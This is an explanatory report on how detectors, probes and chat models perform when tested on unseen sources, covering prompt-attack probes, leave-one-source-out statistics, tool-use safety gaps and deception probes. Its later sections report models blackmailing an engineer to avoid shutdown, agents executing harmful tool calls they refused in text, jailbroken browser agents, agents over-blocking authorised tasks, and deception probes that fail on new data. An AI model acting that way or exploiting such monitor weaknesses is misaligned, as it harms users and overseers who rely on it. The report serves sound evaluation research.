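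Prompt-attack data have the same problem with attack types. Mosscap is the only collection of password-extraction attacks in Fomin's benchmark, so holding it out removes both the source and the attack type. It is therefore unclear how much each contributed to the fall from 99.5% to 79.4%. The company should check which attack types occur at only one customer and report them separately. It could then measure the effect of a new customer by holding out the hospital's examples of attack types that also occur at other customers. For types that occur at only one customer, it could collect examples from a second customer before drawing any conclusion.

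### Settings made of crossed parts

Some deployment settings combine parts that can each occur in other settings. An AI agent, for example, consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that prompts the model, runs its commands and returns the results. A new agent may pair a known model with a known scaffold for the first time, so holding out a whole agent can still leave its model and scaffold in the training data as parts of other agents.

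Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *EarlyEval*, which aims to make agent benchmarks cheaper to run. Their system monitors an agent's run on a task and stops it once the predicted chance of success or failure is high enough. They held out one agent at a time, training the system on past runs by the other agents and testing it on the held-out one. All 16 agents on the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark used the same scaffold, so this tested the system only on new models with a familiar scaffold.

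The TerminalBench experiment used 37 agents, built from several scaffolds and models, on 89 command-line tasks. The first test excluded from training every agent that shared the held-out agent's model, and the second excluded every agent that shared its scaffold. The table shows the results when the system stopped a run at 85% confidence.

| Result at 85% confidence | Model held out | Scaffold held out |
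|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped as successes | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Of these, true successes | 81.8% | 69.0% |
| Runs stopped as failures | 26.8% | 11.2% |
| Of these, true failures | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Steps saved | 35.4% | 17.7% |

A new scaffold made predictions of success less reliable and halved the savings. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because the predictions rely on the rhythm of actions and feedback, which the scaffold sets. Predictions of failure were right slightly more often with the scaffold held out, but the system made far fewer of them. Without a control like Lee and Benes's, some of the difference between the two tests could also come from their leaving different amounts of training data.

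Neither test covers an agent whose model and scaffold are both new. A full grid of six scaffolds and five models would have 30 agents. Leaving out only the test agent keeps 29 for training, leaving out every agent with its model keeps 24, and leaving out every agent with its scaffold keeps 25. Leaving out both groups keeps the 20 agents that share neither its model nor its scaffold.

If the law firm connects the e-mail tool that the bank already uses, the company should hold out some customers and keep the others' e-mail traffic in training. If the firm connects a document system that no current customer has, the company should hold out one customer and one tool at the same time, and test on the traffic that customer received through that tool.

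## From tested sources to the next one

Leave-one-source-out gives the detector company four scores, one per customer. To use them as evidence about the law firm, the company has to treat its customers as a sample of customers in general. The sample size for a claim about a new source is therefore the number of sources, which here is four. Another million messages from the hospital would make the hospital's score more precise, but they wouldn't show how much customers differ.

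### The random-effects model

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they test a prediction model in several hospitals and want to know how it will do in another. They often use a random-effects model, which *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, a plan for such a study, writes in two lines. For source *i*, with measured score *y*ᵢ and true score *θ*ᵢ:

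*y*ᵢ ~ Normal(*θ*ᵢ, *σ*ᵢ²)

*θ*ᵢ ~ Normal(*μ*, *τ*²)

The true score is what the detector would get on unlimited prompts from that source. The first line means that the measured score differs from it by sampling error, with standard deviation *σ*ᵢ. The second means that true scores vary from source to source around a mean *μ*, with standard deviation *τ*. If *σ* is about the same for all *k* sources, their average score has a standard error of

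√((*τ*² + *σ*²) / *k*)

More prompts per source reduce *σ*, but only more sources reduce the *τ* part of the error. With a single source, the company couldn't estimate *τ*, a limit Qiu also notes for benchmarks.

From the model, we can calculate a confidence interval for the mean, which gives a plausible range for *μ*, the average over all sources, and a prediction interval, which gives a plausible range for the true score of the next source. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns that readers sometimes think the confidence interval shows how much results vary between studies, when it only shows how precisely the mean is known. The law firm needs the prediction interval because performance for a single customer can differ from the average.

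### A worked example with six datasets

Fomin held out datasets one at a time. On the six that contain both attacks and benign prompts, the probe's accuracy was 63.1%, 77.7%, 69.1%, 77.8%, 96.7% and 78.6%.

Suppose an evaluator ignores which dataset each prompt came from and treats all 40,992 prompts as independent. Overall accuracy is 74.1%, with a standard error of 0.2 points and a 95% margin of about ±0.4 points. Yet accuracy on each of the six datasets differs from 74.1% by at least 3.6 points.

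Treating each dataset as one observation gives a different answer:

1. The mean of the six accuracies is 77.2%.
2. Their standard deviation is 11.4 points.
3. The standard error of the mean is 11.4 / √6 = 4.6 points. About 80 independent prompts would give the same standard error.
4. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 77.2 ± 2.57 × 4.6, or about 65% to 89%. The multiplier is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because six scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. It comes from the *t* distribution with *k* − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom.
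5. The 95% prediction interval has to allow for the spread between datasets as well as the error in the mean. It is 77.2 ± 2.57 × √(11.4² + 4.6²), or about 46% to 109%.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the normal distribution fits poorly here. A common remedy is to calculate on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* with ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) and has no upper or lower limit. *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records* does this for AUCs because their distribution across studies is often skewed. The six accuracies become 0.54, 1.25, 0.80, 1.25, 3.38 and 1.30, with a mean of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 1.01. The prediction interval is 1.42 ± 2.57 × 1.01 × √(1 + 1/6), or −1.37 to 4.21, which converts back to an accuracy of about 20% to 99%.

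Statisticians disagree slightly about the multiplier. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* gives a formula with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, which would widen the interval to about 17% to 99%. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls that choice ad hoc. With six datasets, a buyer can learn little more from either interval than that the detector could be excellent or useless.

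Very little of the spread comes from sampling error. If the prompts within each dataset are independent, the standard error ranges from 0.2 points on SafeGuard to 1.8 on Deepset, and removing this error would lower the standard deviation of 11.4 by less than 0.1. Collecting more prompts from the same datasets would therefore barely change either interval. The table shows the effect of collecting more datasets, assuming the standard deviation stays at 11.4, and uses the plain percentage scale for simplicity.

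| Sources | Margin for the mean | Margin for the next source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±18.1 points | ±40.5 points |
| 6 | ±11.9 | ±31.6 |
| 12 | ±7.2 | ±26.1 |
| 24 | ±4.8 | ±24.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±22.3 |

As the company tests more sources, the margin for the mean shrinks towards zero, but the margin for the next source never falls below about 22 points, because the detector's performance varies between sources. To narrow that margin further, the company would have to build a detector that performs more evenly, or find out what makes some sources harder and check whether that applies to the law firm.

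### What the interval takes for granted

A prediction interval applies to a new source that resembles the old ones. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* expresses this as exchangeability, which roughly means that nothing known beforehand suggests the new source will score higher or lower than the others. The six datasets are not a random sample of deployments, because researchers published them for their own purposes and Fomin used them because they were available. Fomin accepts that holding out datasets understates how far scores fall in deployment when the datasets were made by similar methods, and that it can understate or overstate the fall when they don't represent real traffic. The interval of 20% to 99% is therefore a better forecast for the next public dataset of this kind than for a law firm.

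The calculation has other weaknesses. One dataset, SafeGuard, has a large influence on the result. Without it, the standard deviation falls from 11.4 to 6.9 and the interval on the percentage scale becomes 52% to 94%. The six scores are also not fully independent, because each comes from a probe trained on the other five datasets. Accuracy depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the detector, and the mix varies widely, with attacks making up 95% of BIPIA but 30% of SafeGuard. A company with enough data should calculate separate intervals for the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

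A cruder method avoids assuming any particular distribution. If the next source is exchangeable with the six, each of the seven is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the next one has a one in seven chance of scoring below 63.1%. By the same reasoning, a fifth customer has a one in five chance of doing worse than all four of the company's customers. The method doesn't estimate how much worse.

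### A test on 29 datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) is mainly about how typing errors affect probes, but it also reports results from holding out each of 29 datasets in turn, all 18 of Fomin's and 11 new ones. Fomin is a co-author and the language model is the same, so the results are not independent confirmation. The new datasets still allow a rough check on the intervals above.

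Two of the 11 datasets contain both attacks and benign prompts. The linear probe's accuracy was 21.7% on AgentDojo, a set of attacks on AI agents, and 94.4% on Jailbreak Classification. Both accuracies are outside the confidence interval for the mean (65% to 89%) and inside the prediction interval (20% to 99%), though AgentDojo's is only just inside. These results illustrate how far accuracy on a new source can be from the average, but two datasets can't validate the prediction interval, especially as the probe also had different training data.

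Across all 29 datasets, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, depending on the type of probe. David and colleagues contrast this with 0.01 under cross-validation, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the second is for AUC and appears to mean 0.01 percentage points. Also, 22 of the 29 datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so "accuracy" means the share of attacks detected for some and the share of benign prompts not flagged for others. A fairer comparison uses AUC on the seven mixed datasets. For the linear probe, the standard deviation of AUC was 0.164 across held-out datasets and 0.0001 across cross-validation folds.

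The cross-validation figure is tiny because every fold contains the datasets in nearly the same proportions. Almost identical scores on five folds therefore provide no evidence about how the detector will do on a new source, though a developer may take them as a sign that it is stable.

David and colleagues tested five types of probe, three of which appear below. Unlike the linear probe, the attention and MultiMax probes combine activations from the whole message.

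| Held-out dataset and measure | Linear | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent attacks caught | 100.0% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
| LLMail attacks caught | 79.0% | 22.7% | 22.4% |
| xLAM benign tool requests flagged | 92.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| APIGen-MT benign tool conversations flagged | 99.6% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Accuracy over all 29, weighted by size | 77.5% | 81.0% | 82.1% |

MultiMax had the best overall accuracy of the five, but this weighted average doesn't show how much the best choice depends on a customer's traffic. The linear probe would be far better than MultiMax for a customer whose attacks looked like InjecAgent's, but unusable for one with traffic like xLAM's.

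A source's score also depends on what else is in the training data. With OpenOrca held out, Fomin's linear probe flagged 2.0% of its benign prompts, while the one in the 29-dataset study flagged 39.1%. Accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1% for Fomin's probe and 40.4% for the other. The two probes read the same layer of the same model but were trained on different datasets with somewhat different settings. If the company adds a fifth customer's data and retrains, it should repeat the whole leave-one-source-out test instead of carrying over the old scores.

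### When the sources are people

Evaluators usually have more sources when they hold out people than when they hold out customers, but the score can still depend on which people they hold out. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, measured this effect for detectors of facial action units, which are facial muscle movements such as raising the upper lip or pressing the lips together. They ran three-fold cross-validation on BP4D+, a standard collection of facial video, keeping each person in a single fold. They did this for four random assignments of people to folds, using the same model and settings each time.

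The F1 score varied from fold to fold, with a 95% margin that averaged ±0.065 over 12 action units. For pressed lips, which are rare in the data, the margin was ±0.156. One reason for the variation is that people differ in how often they make each movement. Tightened eyelids appeared in 60% of labelled frames in one fold and 72% in another. Moving from three folds to five raised the average margin to ±0.099, because each test fold contained fewer people.

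Hinduja and colleagues compare this with 17 models published from 2021 to 2026, whose average F1 scores on BP4D+ range from 0.627 to 0.668, a difference of 0.041. They conclude that much of the ranking may be due to luck in the folds. This probably overstates the role of luck, because their margin describes one action unit in one fold, whereas the published scores are averages over 12 units and usually over several folds, which reduces some of the luck. Models tested on identical folds also share much of it. But when a paper reports a single assignment of people to folds, with no measure of spread, readers cannot judge whether a gain of 0.01 is real.

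They recommend holding out whole datasets as well, partly because this removes the random assignment to folds. Holding out datasets does remove it, but the evaluator then depends on which datasets exist. Hinduja and colleagues had five, which is again a very small sample for predicting performance on a sixth.

### Why thresholds do not carry over

A shift that moves every score equally leaves the AUC unchanged, but it can change the false-positive rate considerably.

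Suppose that scores at the company's current customers are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.20 for benign prompts, a mean of 0.50 for attacks, and a standard deviation of 0.10 for each. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the company sets the threshold at 0.433. The table shows what happens if legal language raises or lowers every score at the law firm by 0.10.

| Setting | Average benign score | Average attack score | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUC |
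|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current customers | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Law firm, scores 0.10 higher | 0.30 | 0.60 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Law firm, scores 0.10 lower | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

The upward shift raises the number of false alarms from about 100 to about 920 per 10,000 benign messages. The downward shift could do more harm, because the firm would see almost no false alarms and might not realise that the detector misses most attacks.

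Real detectors show such shifts. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate of Fomin's probe on held-out benign datasets ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on Enron. The threshold that gave the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Using 0.5 instead lowered F1 on BIPIA by 17 points. Part of the variation in the best threshold reflects the proportion of attacks in each dataset. Almost every prompt in BIPIA is an attack, so a detector that flags nearly everything gets a high F1 score there.

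Hinduja and colleagues found a similar pattern when they held out each of their five datasets with the threshold fixed at 0.5. For raising the upper lip, F1 was on average 0.472 lower on the held-out dataset than on the datasets used for training, while AUC was only 0.071 lower. For tightening the eyelids, the differences were 0.386 and 0.027. The threshold is again only part of the cause, because F1 also falls when a movement is rarer. The upper lip is raised in 65% of labelled frames in BP4D+ but in 1% of those in a collection of videos of people in pain.

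Even a perfectly adjusted threshold can't help a detector that ranks attacks and benign prompts poorly. David and colleagues reset the threshold on each of the seven mixed datasets so that exactly 1% of its benign prompts raised an alarm. The linear probe then caught 38.9% of attacks on average, compared with 97.4% under cross-validation. The rate ranged from 0.5% on AgentDojo to 93.5% on SafeGuard. This adjustment needs labelled benign prompts from the new source, so the results measure the detector together with local calibration, whereas a fixed threshold measures the detector as a new customer would first receive it.

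Choosing a threshold on the existing customers' pooled prompts can also hide a high false-positive rate for one of them. Suppose the shop supplies 9,000 benign prompts and the hospital 1,000. A threshold that flags 0.2% of the shop's prompts and 8.2% of the hospital's gives 100 false alarms in 10,000 prompts. The company could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 1%, although the hospital's rate is about eight times as high. It is safer to choose a threshold that keeps the rate at or below 1% for every customer used to set it, then check it on the held-out customer.

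When Fomin chose a stricter threshold that cut the average false-positive rate on benign datasets from 6.8% to 0.4%, the detection rate for jailbreaks fell from 71.2% to 20.4%. The company therefore can't protect itself against an unknown shift just by setting a very high threshold.

### What to report

A buyer can judge how far a held-out score applies to its own case if the developer states five things:

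- The unit held out, such as a prompt, user, customer or dataset, and anything the training and test data still share.
- The number of those units, next to the number of prompts.
- The score for every unit, with the detection rate and false-positive rate given separately. AUC should be calculated within each unit. In the 29-dataset study, one probe's AUC averaged 0.844 within datasets but was 0.747 when David and colleagues pooled the scores.
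- The worst score and the unit it came from, because a buyer who resembles that unit should expect something similar.
- The rule for setting the threshold, including which data the developer used and whether the threshold stayed the same for every unit.

The table applies this list to the linear probes in the two prompt-attack studies.

| Item | Fomin | David and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit held out | One public dataset | One public dataset |
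| Number of units | 17 (6 mixed, 6 attacks only, 5 benign only) | 29 (7 mixed, 9 attacks only, 13 benign only) |
| Accuracy across units | 42.8% to 99.6% | 0.4% to 100% |
| Lowest detection rate, attack-only datasets | 42.8% (HarmBench) | 43.0% (HarmBench) |
| Highest false-positive rate, benign-only datasets | 17.4% (Enron) | 99.6% (APIGen-MT) |
| Threshold rule | 0.5 for every dataset | 0.5 for every dataset |

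Weighted by dataset size, the overall accuracies of the two probes are 81.8% and 77.5%, about four points apart. The highest false-positive rate rose from 17.4% in the first study to 99.6% in the second, mainly because the second included long benign conversations with tool use and the first did not.

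## How far performance falls in new settings

Holding out whole datasets lowered the AUC of Fomin's attack probes by 8 to 17 points. Other systems have lost anywhere from a point or two to all ability to tell one class from the other in a new setting. The losses vary partly because the systems and settings differ, and partly because researchers count different things as a loss.

### Chat models and unfamiliar users

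In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested whether a chat model fine-tuned on some people's prompts works for other people, or for later users of the same service. Wild-Time had covered change over time in other fields, and this study, known as LENS, adds user groups and regions. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between the public and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 English conversations and used only the first prompt and answer from each.

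They built 192 settings, each with training data from one place or period and test prompts from another.

- For time (64 settings), they sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months. Models trained on earlier months and answered prompts from a later one.
- For user groups (56 settings), they treated each IP address as a user and formed eight groups, based on when a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day.
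- For regions (72 settings), they used nine cities and states, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave 27 training sets. The region sets had 5,000 prompts each and the others had 10,000, for a total of about 225,000. Fine-tuning three base models on each set produced 81 models. The study's total of 4.68 million training prompts is larger because each set is counted again for every setting and base model that uses it.

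In each setting, the model trained elsewhere (the outside model) and a matched model answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The matched model had the same base and the same amount of training data, but its data included the period, group or region the test prompts came from.

| What was new | Outside model lost | Won | Tied | Lost, ties excluded | Prompt similarity (MAUVE) |
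|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later month | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% | 54% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% | 98% | 0.61 |
| Region | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 99% | 0.05 |
| Nothing (random samples) | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | 0.96 |

MAUVE compares two collections of text using a language model's internal representations. A value near 1 means the collections contain similar kinds of text in similar proportions, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

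Seegmiller and Preum report a 73% average loss. This is the share of comparisons that the outside models lost, so it does not measure how much worse their answers were. If one model's answers all deserved 8.0 out of 10 and another's all deserved 7.9, a judge who always noticed the difference would report a 100% loss rate for the second model. The 73% is therefore not comparable with a fall in accuracy or AUC.

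The models trained on older prompts lost 44% of comparisons, while two equally good models with the same share of ties would each lose about 41%. The study reports that losses grew as the training data got older, but the growth must be small. The loss rate's standard deviation across the time settings was about 5 points, which is roughly what chance alone would produce with 100 prompts per setting.

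### Why the losses for time and users are not comparable

The table does not show that new users lower performance twice as much as the passing of time, because the matched models differ too much between the two tests. For a test on month 7, the matched model trained on equal shares of data from months 0 to 7, so only an eighth of its data came from month 7 itself. If the outside model trained on months 0 to 3, half of the matched model's data came from those same months. For user groups and regions, the matched model trained entirely on data from the target group, which gave it a much larger advantage.

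Measured differences between prompts do not explain the gap either. Models lost twice as often across user groups as across months, even though prompts were slightly more similar across user groups. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of comparisons, although the similarity between the two sets of prompts (a MAUVE score of 0.54) was the same as the average across months.

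Near-copies of test prompts in the training data may explain part of the gap. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but in a small sample of prompts, they found that heavy users often reuse a template, and one template appeared several times. Their Pennsylvania examples are all requests for scripts about American college sports, and their Massachusetts examples are all requests for a detailed story. A few heavy users could therefore supply much of a region's data. If so, the matched model was trained on the test users' own templates, which would not help it with different people in Pennsylvania. Language may also contribute, because one of the Paris examples is in French despite the filter for English.

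Even so, a loss rate of 98% against the matched model is surprising, because both models start from the same base and learn to imitate answers from the same OpenAI models. Seegmiller and Preum compared random samples of WildChat with each other to find the normal value of MAUVE, but they did not train two models on separate random samples and have GPT-4o compare their answers, which would help to explain the result. Those two models should win about equally often. If they did not, something in the procedure would be favouring the matched model. A second useful control would train the matched model on data from people in the target group who wrote none of the test prompts.

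The study shows that prompts from one service differ between periods, users and places. Its results suggest that answers are worse for unfamiliar users, but a developer can't use the 88% figure to estimate how much worse.

### From chat to tools

A chat model only writes text, but an agent can also issue tool calls, which are commands that other software carries out, such as querying a database or sending a payment. Developers have done much of their safety training and testing in chat, so giving a model tools can put it in a setting that neither the training nor the testing covered.

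Anthropic blames this mismatch for one well-known failure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier case study in which models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic considered whether its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour came from the pretrained model and later training had failed to suppress it. According to a shorter account of the same work, *teaching claude why*, the second explanation is largely right, and the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training had used chat data. This is a company's diagnosis of its own models, but it is more credible because it reflects badly on the company's training.

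Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to its blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment. If the developers had trained on some of the blackmail scenarios and tested on the rest, the score would probably have looked excellent, and they would have needed a test built from other situations to see that the improvement was narrow.

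Several studies in 2026 isolated the effect of tools by giving models the same requests with and without them. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts that models consistently refused in text led to violations once the models had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counts cases in which a model refuses a request in text but carries it out with a tool. For example, a model might decline in its written answer to look up patient records while issuing the tool call that retrieves them, and an evaluator who reads only the text would record a refusal.

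*Mind the GAP* also cites a browser agent based on GPT-4o that attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts to get past the agent's refusals, so both the wording and the setting differed from the chat test.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) measured the gap between refusing harmful requests in chat and acting safely with tools, using five models and 2,304 prompts. At worst, a model behaved unsafely with tools on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. With a gap of that size, a model that refused 90 of 100 harmful requests in chat would act unsafely on about 59 of those 90 when given tools, and handle about 31 safely. A model's refusal rate in chat was also a poor guide to its safety with tools, so a buyer can't assume that the model with the best chat score is the safest agent.

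The same study found that the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker in four of the five models when they were choosing an action, and that a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, mostly by making the model issue no call. The tools therefore seem to do more than switch off a refusal the model would otherwise have made.

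Agents can also be too cautious. *AgentBoundary* (2026) varies whether a task looks risky and whether the user has authorised it, within a single workflow. GPT-5.5 completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. It blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, so a test containing only unauthorised actions would have given it an almost perfect score.

### Training that did carry over

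Some safety training has improved behaviour in settings far from the training data. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model trained on examples of beneficial traits with a baseline trained using the same amount of computing power. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams or projects had built independently, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It also did better on a test of deceptive tool use, although its training had not specifically targeted tool use.

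Gains on so many evaluations are good evidence that a change in training can have broad effects, because no single test format could account for them. But the 9.1-point gain is measured against a baseline, so it does not show how the model's behaviour in new settings compares with its behaviour on the training traits, or how often it still misbehaves. Many of the evaluations probably overlap in what they measure, so they amount to fewer than 53 separate confirmations. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in deployment.

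*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports another success. Models trained to admit factual mistakes they had just made also became more honest about their conduct in very different situations, including when questioned about hidden objectives. In those tests, an instruction in the prompt gave the model its objective. The researchers caution that the result might not hold for objectives acquired during training, which are more worrying for an auditor.

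Results on the training distribution cannot show which of these outcomes to expect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. Both models might score the same on a random sample held out from the fine-tuning data, because they behave differently in situations that the data do not cover.

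### Probes for deception and other behaviour

Developers want to catch bad behaviour that training failed to prevent, and probes can look for it using little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. Several teams have now tested such probes on data outside their training sets.

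Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of three behaviours: deception, recognising that a situation has high stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. For the deception data, they inserted each of 306 true statements as the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They cut the last five words of each statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and let the probe read only the rest.

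For each behaviour, one test used a held-out fifth of the training collection and another used data from elsewhere. The table gives the range of AUCs over the five probes. The last two columns show how often the attention probe detected the behaviour in each test when the threshold allowed 1% false positives on that test's data.

| Behaviour | New data | AUC, held-out fifth | AUC, new data | Caught, held-out fifth | Caught, new data |
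|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | AI Liar | 0.948–1.000 | 0.818–0.992 | too few examples | too few examples |
| Deception | Roleplaying | 0.948–1.000 | 0.554–0.706 | too few examples | 4.9% |
| High stakes | Anthropic-HH | 0.885–0.996 | 0.686–0.774 | 94.4% | 7.3% |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic | 0.928–0.976 | 0.802–0.879 | 86.5% | 5.0% |

Bajwa and Poesio also pool the two new deception sets, Roleplaying and AI Liar, which gives AUCs of 0.57 to 0.72. That range mostly reflects Roleplaying, which supplies 742 of the 796 examples. On AI Liar alone, four of the five probes stayed above 0.95. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive versions have exactly the same answer and differ only in the instructions before it, whereas in Roleplaying the instructions are the same and the answers differ. How far performance fell therefore depended heavily on whether the new data was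 constructed like the training data.

The sycophancy test is also fairly close to the training data. The new prompts concern arithmetic instead of subjects such as cities and companies, but a professor still states a belief and the model still replies in one line. AUC fell by only about 0.1 for most probes, but the attention probe's detection rate dropped from 86.5% to 5.0%, and the best of the five probes caught only 20%. The threshold was reset for the new data, so a shift in all the scores cannot explain the drop. The probes had lost most of their ability to score sycophantic replies above the highest-scoring honest ones, which matters most when few false alarms can be tolerated.

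Earlier teams scored higher on Roleplaying and Anthropic-HH, about 0.96 on each, using 70-billion-parameter models. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the difference, but they also cite a direct test in which the same kind of high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. That gain of 0.03 is too small to explain most of the 0.2 gap, so details of the data and training probably matter too.

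### Holding out the wrong thing

The held-out fifth in the deception experiment contained new facts but the same two instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and ways of averaging activations, and tested them on other deception data. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Holding out only facts is therefore a weak test, because it leaves the instructions, the most important factor, unchanged.

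With a standard pair of instructions, a single probe's AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 over ten deception datasets, with a mean of 0.689 and a standard deviation of 0.165. If we treat the ten as a sample of possible datasets, the 95% prediction interval for an eleventh runs from about 0.30 to 1. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the model's activations contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in almost every dataset, but a probe trained on other data often failed to separate them.

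The lowest score, 0.374, was on a set of questions that pressured the model to lie. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about a software fault before two crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when the model departs from its assigned role, rather than when it says something false.

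Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the mean AUC to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels, which is the "oracle" selection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn about. The best single probe chosen on separate validation examples reached only 0.721. In a fairer check, they chose a probe on half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance. A company can therefore choose a better probe if it has some labelled examples from its own setting. Otherwise, it has to guess which kind of deception it will face.

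Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on each of three kinds of deception and tested them on the other two: false answers to factual questions, lies told in character, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe (MASK). The table shows the AUCs for the largest of four Gemma 3 models.

| Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on role play | Tested on MASK |
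|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.15 means the probe usually scored honest answers higher than deceptive ones. Reversing its output would give 0.85, but a user would need labelled data from the new setting to know to do this. Across all four model sizes, the 24 AUCs for transfer to a different kind of deception average 0.52, close to chance.

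Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the factual examples labelled "deceptive", the model had answered correctly despite its instructions to lie. The probes detected these examples as well as they detected real lies, with AUCs of at least 0.998 for both. They may therefore detect the instruction to deceive, or an intention to follow it, whether or not a lie results. A split within that dataset can't reveal this labelling error, because the test labels contain it too.

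One of Kumar's results is more encouraging. Probes trained on plain text did much worse when the model wrote in an unusual style, such as a pirate's or a poet's, and probes on the largest model did no better than chance. After training on four styles, the probes reached an average AUC of about 0.98 on four styles they had not seen. More varied training data can evidently make a probe robust to some changes. However, Kumar tested this only on new styles, so the result does not show that varied training data also works for new kinds of deception.

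A probe that ranks realistic agent records well may still not be accurate enough to use. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of a Gemini agent through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations for signs of falsification. The probe's AUC was 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. An agent may take many turns in one task, so flagging even 1% of neutral turns could produce many false alarms.

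### Clinical models at later dates and in other hospitals

Researchers studied real shifts between places long before these probes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects such shifts into a general benchmark for machine learning. Medical researchers traditionally test prediction models on later patients (temporal validation, which corresponds to a time split) and on patients elsewhere (external validation, which corresponds to a source split).

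Reviews differ on whether temporal validation counts as external validation. *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition*, a review of models for knee-replacement patients, includes it. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, does not, and finds external validation in 27 of 75 studies. A model tested only on later patients from its own hospital would be "externally validated" in the first review but not in the second, so readers need to check which hospitals and dates the test patients came from.

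*Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* reviews models that predict a drop in blood pressure after anaesthesia begins. In tests on later patients, AUCs ranged from 0.697 to 0.893. The reviewers excluded an implausible score of 1.000 from a test with 318 patients, which they attribute to overfitting, leakage or chance. The only model with a true external test scored 0.654. This lower score is consistent with performance falling more at a new hospital than in a new year, but the figures come from different models, and a single external result is very weak evidence.

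Comparing the same model's results across settings is more informative. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* reports that AUC was lower in external tests than in internal ones in most studies that allowed a direct comparison. The external hospitals were often similar to the original ones or belonged to related health systems, so the drop could be larger at a less similar hospital.

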